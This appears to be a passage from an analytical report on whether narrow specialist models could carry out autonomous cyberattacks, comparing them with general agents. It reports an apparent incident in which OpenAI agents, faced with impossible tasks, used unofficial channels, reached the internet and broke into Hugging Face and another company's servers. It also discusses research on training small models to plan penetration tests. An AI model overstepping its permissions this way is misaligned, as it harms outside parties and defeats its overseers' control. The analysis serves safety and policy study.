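The incident gives some support to the view that narrow specialist models could be combined to carry out an attack like this. A few agents made the discoveries that gave them access to Hugging Face, and others could then use those discoveries without repeating the search. For example, OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the method for running commands on a server. A narrow specialist might do the same, since following a tested method is usually easier than inventing one. It could also have handled familiar work such as searching public files for exposed credentials.

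But these agents were general models, and they kept roles only while those roles were useful. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined the attack, many from unrelated projects. Each could move to whatever work seemed most useful. A team of specialists could not have changed direction so easily, because those trained for the abandoned projects would have had nothing to do, and the team would have needed other specialists for an attack that nobody had planned a few days earlier.

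The difference also affects how much danger an unsupervised system poses. The Vienna specialist usually ran out of turns when it faced an unfamiliar weakness. OpenAI's agents responded to impossible tasks by asking strangers for help, getting onto the internet and searching another company's servers. This flexibility helped them get around obstacles, but it also turned a failed test into an attack. A specialist that stays within its job even when it is failing is less likely to do this.

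The effect of the group's size is harder to judge. METR believes the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. In its clearest examples, from the projects before the attack, agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and left the results for other agents. But METR says it cannot easily tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them from their goals.

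OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps in the break-in to one instance of the research model, while METR describes different agents making successive discoveries. If a single agent did most of the important work, the attack is weaker evidence for division of labour than the number of agents involved suggests.

METR's evidence is also limited because its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI. They caught the model making errors and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The classifications of why agents joined the attack and who coordinated them depend on the model's judgements, but the broad outline of the attack does not.

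Nobody designed the agents' organisation, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, normally through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes the improvised message boards grew out of that training. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for communicating through unofficial channels or breaking into parts of its environment when the proper tools did not work. A general model without this training might have been just as good at hacking but given up on the impossible tasks.

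## Whether planning and recovery can be trained as narrow skills

OpenAI's agents kept working on impossible tasks in July 2026 partly because OpenAI had trained them to be persistent. Supporters of the specialist view can argue that if training can make a model persistent, it might also teach a small model to plan an attack or recover when something goes wrong. The main objection to a team of specialists has been that no model on it can do either. If such training worked, the team would need two more specialists instead of a generalist to lead it.

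How plausible it is to train planning and recovery as narrow skills depends on what the model has to learn. Planning within a familiar domain means choosing well among known kinds of moves, as a chess program does. Recovery from a familiar failure might mean recognising that a program is missing and installing it. Adaptation means handling a situation unlike anything in training, which the Vienna specialist mostly failed to do when it encountered Docker. A small model could plan well in a familiar domain and recover from familiar failures, but still fail when it has to adapt.

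### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that broad ability can come from many bounded services, some of which coordinate others, without any single agent having to do everything. He names long-term planning as one service that such a system could develop, alongside engineering design and scientific inquiry.

Drexler explains how the services would fit together by imagining all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close to one another. Each service covers a region of that space. When a task arrives, software locates it in the space and sends it to the nearest suitable service. This matching is the easy part, since a search method Drexler cites could already find the nearest neighbours among more than ten million points in milliseconds.

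Some tasks will not be covered by any existing specialist model. Drexler proposes a service that builds other services, which would train a new model for the unfamiliar task. If existing training methods failed, broader services that use more resources would do AI research to find new ones. He acknowledges that adding a missing skill is slow and that its first use takes data and computing power.

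Those costs would matter in a network attack. Training the Vienna specialist was cheap, but only after Normann and colleagues had written software to generate its practice machines. An attacker who came across Docker halfway through an intrusion would have to recognise what the specialist lacked, build suitable practice machines and train it again. A person might be able to spend a week on this if the stolen access lasted that long. A system acting without human direction would have to do it all alone, and a system that could do so would hardly be a collection of narrow specialists. Drexler's solution therefore still requires whoever or whatever develops the specialists to have general ability.

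Drexler's services may also have broad knowledge. Translation, one of his examples, is a bounded task, but he thinks a translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) similarly calls a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few things, however complex it is inside. By that definition, a frontier model that accepted only requests to plan network attacks would be a specialist. Drexler could therefore be right about services even if small, cheap models can't plan.

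Efficiency is another argument for specialists. A chess program plays far better than a chatbot and uses far less computing power, so a general model that needs a good chess move should call the chess program. The system that assigns the work may not need to be the most capable part, just as a manager can direct engineers who know more than she does. But chess moves are easy to delegate because the rules are fixed and the request is clear. A person or model still has to recognize when a situation calls for a particular specialist, and in an attack that may be most of the planning.

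Drexler wrote before large general models became the usual starting point for specialised ones. The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that his report neglected large general models and gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. The specialists in the attack studies started as general models, so it is hard to tell how much of their planning comes from the narrow training.

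### Objections to joining up the services

Richard Ngo, who discussed these ideas with Drexler, doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he gives the example of writing the post itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He does not see how one service could understand the view while another wrote the post.

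An intrusion is somewhat similar, because an attacker's picture of the network changes with each discovery, and a password found in one place can change the meaning of a file found earlier. But Incalmo kept much of that picture in an ordinary software database, and small general models could plan from it. A network attack may be easier to write down as a list of facts than a philosophical disagreement.

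Ngo also argues that different tasks often need the same abilities, so building these into one system would be more efficient than training them separately into many. He expects that combining services for new tasks will require a broad understanding of the world. He anticipates Drexler's reply that the system coordinating the services could also be made of bounded services, and says the disagreement would then be about how competitive such a coordinator is.

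A company may choose what to build on competitiveness alone, but competitiveness is a much weaker guide to danger, because an attacker doesn't need the most efficient system, only one that works often enough. Ngo is also discussing a coordinator for arbitrary tasks. One that only plans network attacks would need less understanding, though still more than a specialist in privilege escalation.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen distinguishes tools, which only give answers for people to act on, from agents, which act. He argues that agents will be better at acting and at learning, because they can choose what to try and so gather the information they most need. A model trained only on records of expert work may have large gaps in its understanding, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and the records therefore contain few examples of what happens after one.

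This is a good explanation of why imitation might fail to teach recovery. But Branwen's contrast between tools and agents is different from the contrast between narrow and general models, and one of his main examples, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, is very narrow. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself. In self-play it explored positions that had never appeared in the human games, and it went from professional strength to superhuman, but it could still only play Go. If Branwen is right, a developer who wants a specialist to recover from mistakes should let it make them during training, as the Vienna group did.

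There is also a statistical argument for learning many things at once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues relate it to Stein's paradox, which concerns the estimation of three or more quantities that may have nothing to do with one another. Suppose someone measures $d$ quantities once each, with measurements $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ and the same known error variance $\sigma^2$ for each. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. A standard alternative shrinks all the measurements towards zero by a factor that depends on all of them together:

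$$\hat{\theta}=\left(1-\frac{(d-2)\sigma^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x.$$

When $d$ is at least 3, this estimate has a smaller expected total squared error than the separate estimates, whatever the true values are. Learning from pooled data can therefore be better even when the subjects seem unrelated.

However, the guarantee applies to the total, and the estimate of any one quantity may get worse. The paradox therefore doesn't show that a generalist will do better at a particular task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the argument ignores the computing required, which may be much greater for the general system. And a specialist built on a general model has already benefited from pooled learning, which weakens the argument against such specialists.

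### A model trained to choose attack strategies

Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) tried to train planning directly in *Pen-Strategist*, starting with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. At each point in a practice attack, the model receives a summary of what the attacker has done and found, and the latest step with its result. It has to choose the next strategy and explain why.

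The team collected 2,165 examples from 240 deliberately vulnerable machines with published solutions. For 40 machines, a person followed the published solution and recorded the reason for each decision. For the other 200, Claude Code converted the solutions into the same format without attacking anything.

In training, the model wrote four strategies for each situation. GPT-4o compared each strategy with the reference answer on four criteria, including whether it reached the same decision and used similar tools. The model also earned rewards for using the right format, keeping its answer short and writing in English. As in the Vienna study, training favoured strategies that scored above their group's average, but this version also divides by the spread of the rewards:

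$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward for strategy $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of its rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Because of the division, rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 have practically the same effect as rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. If the judge is slightly inconsistent, its errors can push the model as hard as real differences in quality.

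Unlike the Vienna model, which was rewarded for taking control of a machine, this model was rewarded for output that resembled a written answer. No commands ran during its training. In Branwen's terms, it is a tool trained on experts' records, even though the training method was reinforcement learning.

The table gives results from four of the tests. In every row except the last, the general model is the best one that Ginige and colleagues compared on that test. In the last row, the comparison is with the original version of AutoPentester, an automated attack system.

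| Test | What the score counts | Base model | Trained planner | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies for unseen machines | Similarity to the reference, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.65 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| CTFKnow | Correct multiple-choice answers | 72.4% | 85.7% | 92.3% (GPT-5-mini) |
| PicoCTF puzzles | Puzzles solved in 100 attempts | 5 | 17 | 13 (GPT-5) |
| Three practice machines | Subtasks completed, out of 57 | Not tested | 34 | 28 (original AutoPentester) |

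The main result, in the first row, is an 87 percent improvement over the base model. But the judge used the same criteria in the test as in training, and only the trained planner had been trained on them. Another model could lose points for proposing a different attack that would also have worked. In an example from the paper, the base model listed several things to try, and the trained planner picked one of them and described how to do it. Some of the improvement may come from learning to choose a single plan, as the reference answers do. That is useful in a planner, but it is a smaller achievement than finding plans the base model could not produce.

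When each model wrote one strategy, the trained planner outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, by 0.08. When each wrote five and the researchers counted only the best, the gap narrowed to 0.02, with scores of 0.77 and 0.75. The general model could usually produce something close to the reference answer, but it was less likely than the planner to do so on the first attempt.

The puzzle results matter more because a solved puzzle doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. They also involve some transfer, since the training examples came from attacks on machines. The rise from 5 to 17 solutions is probably real, but the difference between 17 and GPT-5's 13 could easily be due to chance. The multiple-choice test is weak evidence of skill at attacks, because general models have done very well on such questions and still failed at most puzzles.

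### How much of an attack the planner improved

Ginige and colleagues also replaced GPT-5 with the trained planner in three existing attack systems and tested them on six practice machines. The proportion of subtasks completed rose by 43 to 53 percent, depending on the system. In one of the three, PentestGPT, a person still carries out the commands. With the trained planner, two of the systems completed more subtasks than Claude Code, which completed about 46 percent working alone.

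A smaller experiment on three machines separates planning from execution. The paper's percentages correspond to the 57 subtasks in the table if each version ran three times on each machine. The original system completed 28 of them, and the version with the trained planner completed 34. The researchers then added a second small model, a classifier that assigns each strategy to one of nine broad actions and picks from 11 tools, and the total rose to 38.

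Planning errors fell from four to two with the trained planner, and the classifier eliminated attempts to use unavailable tools. But the total number of failures stayed at nine in every version, with more of them in building exploits or in a category the researchers call "other". There were also nine runs, so every run may still have ended in failure. The paper reports completed subtasks, and a planner can raise that number without completing any attack. The result resembles that of the Canadian experiments, where a better plan exposed the executor's weakness.

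Twelve security experts also ranked strategies for five written scenarios each. They ranked the trained planner's strategy first more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.4 percentage points, or about two rankings out of 60. It is still impressive that a 14-billion-parameter model did about as well in this survey as a much larger one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest comparison model named in the paper, and it appears only in this survey. The strongest ones named in the other tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the paper doesn't name any model from Anthropic's stronger Opus line in its tests.

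The examples cover some parts of planning much better than others. Only 76 concern moving to another machine and 63 concern keeping access, so the model had little practice in planning across a network of many hosts. About a tenth of the next steps are to end the task and ask permission to write the report. Because the published solutions lead to success, a model can learn from these steps when an attack is finished without learning when to give up on a target.

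One of the classifier's nine actions is to analyse what the previous steps found and look for a way to attack. The classifier can recognise when this is the next step, but another model has to do the analysis. Including actions like this makes a list of component skills look more complete than it is.

Ginige and colleagues repeated the training with other base models, and general ability still seemed to matter. In that comparison, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.16 to 0.33 and Qwen3-14B from 0.39 to 0.74. Training roughly doubled both scores, but the smaller model finished below where the larger one started. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the gap between them grew from 0.23 to 0.41, and one would expect it to shrink if narrow training could replace general ability.

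Pen-Strategist is therefore reasonable evidence that narrow training can help a small model choose better next moves on the kind of machine it was trained on. CheckMate's fixed program had already shown that planning an attack on one application does not always need a strong language model. Neither system shows that a narrow planner can direct an attack across an unfamiliar network.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

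Supporters of the generalist view might reply that planning can't be a separate skill because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) provide much of the evidence for this pattern in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Then they used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that can account for most of the differences in the scores.

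In their model, each AI model $m$ has a short list of abilities $S_m$, and its result on test $i$ is a weighted combination of them:

$$B_{i,m}\approx\gamma_i^{\top}S_m.$$

A single component, close to a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three components together explained about 97 percent. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Earlier work that Ruan and colleagues cite similarly found that one factor explained 85 percent of the variation on a different pair of leaderboards.

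The abilities also predicted performance on harder tasks. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes their method as more accurate than predicting from computing power or number of parameters alone. This makes it valuable for forecasting what the next general model will be able to do.

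It does not follow that a task requires general ability. Within each model family, Ruan and colleagues found that the main component rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training,

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,$$

where $C_m$ is the computing power and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ depend on the family $f$. Developers who spend more on a general model usually give it more of everything, including more text about history, more mathematics and more code. The scores would then rise together even if the skills had nothing to do with one another. Larger cities have more dentists and more bakeries, but a baker doesn't need a dentist to make bread.

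A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are eight entirely separate skills, differences in computing power explain 80 percent of the variation in each, and the rest is unrelated. Any two of the skills would have a correlation of 0.8. The main component would explain

$$\frac{1+7\times 0.8}{8}=82.5\%$$

of the variation across the eight tests, about what Ruan and colleagues found. This doesn't show that the skills really are separate, only that the data look much the same either way.

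Developers build specialists to break this pattern, by training one skill and leaving the others alone. Ruan and colleagues' sample already included models trained specifically on code, such as StarCoder, and one component largely reflected programming ability. In a sample full of narrow specialists, the main component would presumably explain less of the variation. A specialist for privilege escalation can now outperform much larger models at that task, which a prediction based on its average score would have missed.

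The correlation is also poor evidence for the specialist side, because skills that can be trained separately may still depend on one another during an attack. Testing this would require changing one ability while holding the others fixed, then measuring performance on the whole task. The comparison of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B comes close to this for planning, since both models had the same narrow training. It suggests that the underlying general model makes a large difference.

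### Training a model to recover

None of these tests measures recovery separately. Pen-Strategist's model receives the result of the previous step, so it could learn to respond to a failure, but Ginige and colleagues did not report how often it did. The Vienna study gives a better hint, because its student models learned more from a teacher model that had to search for the solution itself. Reinforcement learning could also help train recovery, since it rewards attempts that succeed after a mistake.

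A developer can also cause failures on purpose, by removing a program or changing a password during practice. This should work well for installation problems, which were most of the obstacles in the Fudan experiment. It works less well if the developer has to imagine every failure beforehand. Branwen's argument suggests that an agent can find the gaps itself by exploring, as AlphaGo did. But the rules of Go generate every possible position, while a simulated network contains only the software and mistakes its builders put there, so exploring it won't expose the agent to any other products.

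How much this matters depends on how often real attacks run into kinds of obstacle that were absent from training. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate this, called the Good–Turing estimate. If someone has recorded $N$ obstacles, and $n_1$ kinds of obstacle appeared exactly once among them, the chance that the next obstacle will be of a new kind is roughly

$$\hat{q}=\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

Suppose a developer has recorded 1,000 obstacles, and 50 kinds appeared only once. The next obstacle then has about a 5 percent chance of being a new kind. With one obstacle per step, this is the same rate that limited otherwise perfect specialists to a 19 percent chance of finishing 32 steps.

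The estimate could help settle the disagreement about whether obstacles in real networks are varied but finite. As the developer collects more records, the number of kinds seen only once should fall towards zero if the obstacles are finite, but stay high if new kinds keep appearing. The estimate assumes that the recorded obstacles come from the same sort of networks the team will attack. Records from practice machines would probably make $\hat{q}$ too low, because real companies have old software, odd configurations and defenders who change things. The attack studies do not report the counts needed for this estimate.

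Recovery also depends on noticing that something has gone wrong, which is easier to train when software can check the result. A failed installation produces an error message, but a false belief about a grader, like the one that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, may not. Training that rewards a model for continuing after a failure could make this problem worse, unless it also sometimes rewards stopping.

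### Obstacles of a new kind

AlphaGo shows that a narrow system can handle new situations when the rules, pieces and goal stay the same. Almost every serious game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and AlphaGo could deal with these positions without general intelligence. Similarly, a small model can learn to solve unseen puzzles from a family it has practised, but how it would do with a different kind of puzzle remains unknown.

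The Vienna study covers both sorts of novelty. Its specialist coped with new machines that had familiar kinds of weakness but mostly failed on Docker. Pen-Strategist's puzzle results are somewhat more encouraging, because the model had trained on a different type of exercise. However, published puzzles and practice machines use many of the same techniques, and the trained planner never solved nine of the 20 puzzles.

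A better experiment would vary how many kinds of weakness a model practises on and test it on kinds left out of its training. If a model trained on ten kinds solved 20 percent of the unfamiliar cases, and the same model trained on 50 kinds solved 80 percent, practice within one domain would be teaching it to adapt. If its success stayed near 20 percent, each new kind of weakness would need its own training. The experiment should also include networks where the model has to abandon its original plan, because a model could learn to use unfamiliar software and still fail to recognise that it is attacking the wrong machine.

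Even a good result would leave it unclear whether the model counted as narrow, because a model that could plan, recover and adapt across most networks would be a generalist within network attacks. It might still be small enough to run on a single graphics card and far below any threshold for training compute. Its size and availability would then matter more to a regulator than whether it was called narrow.
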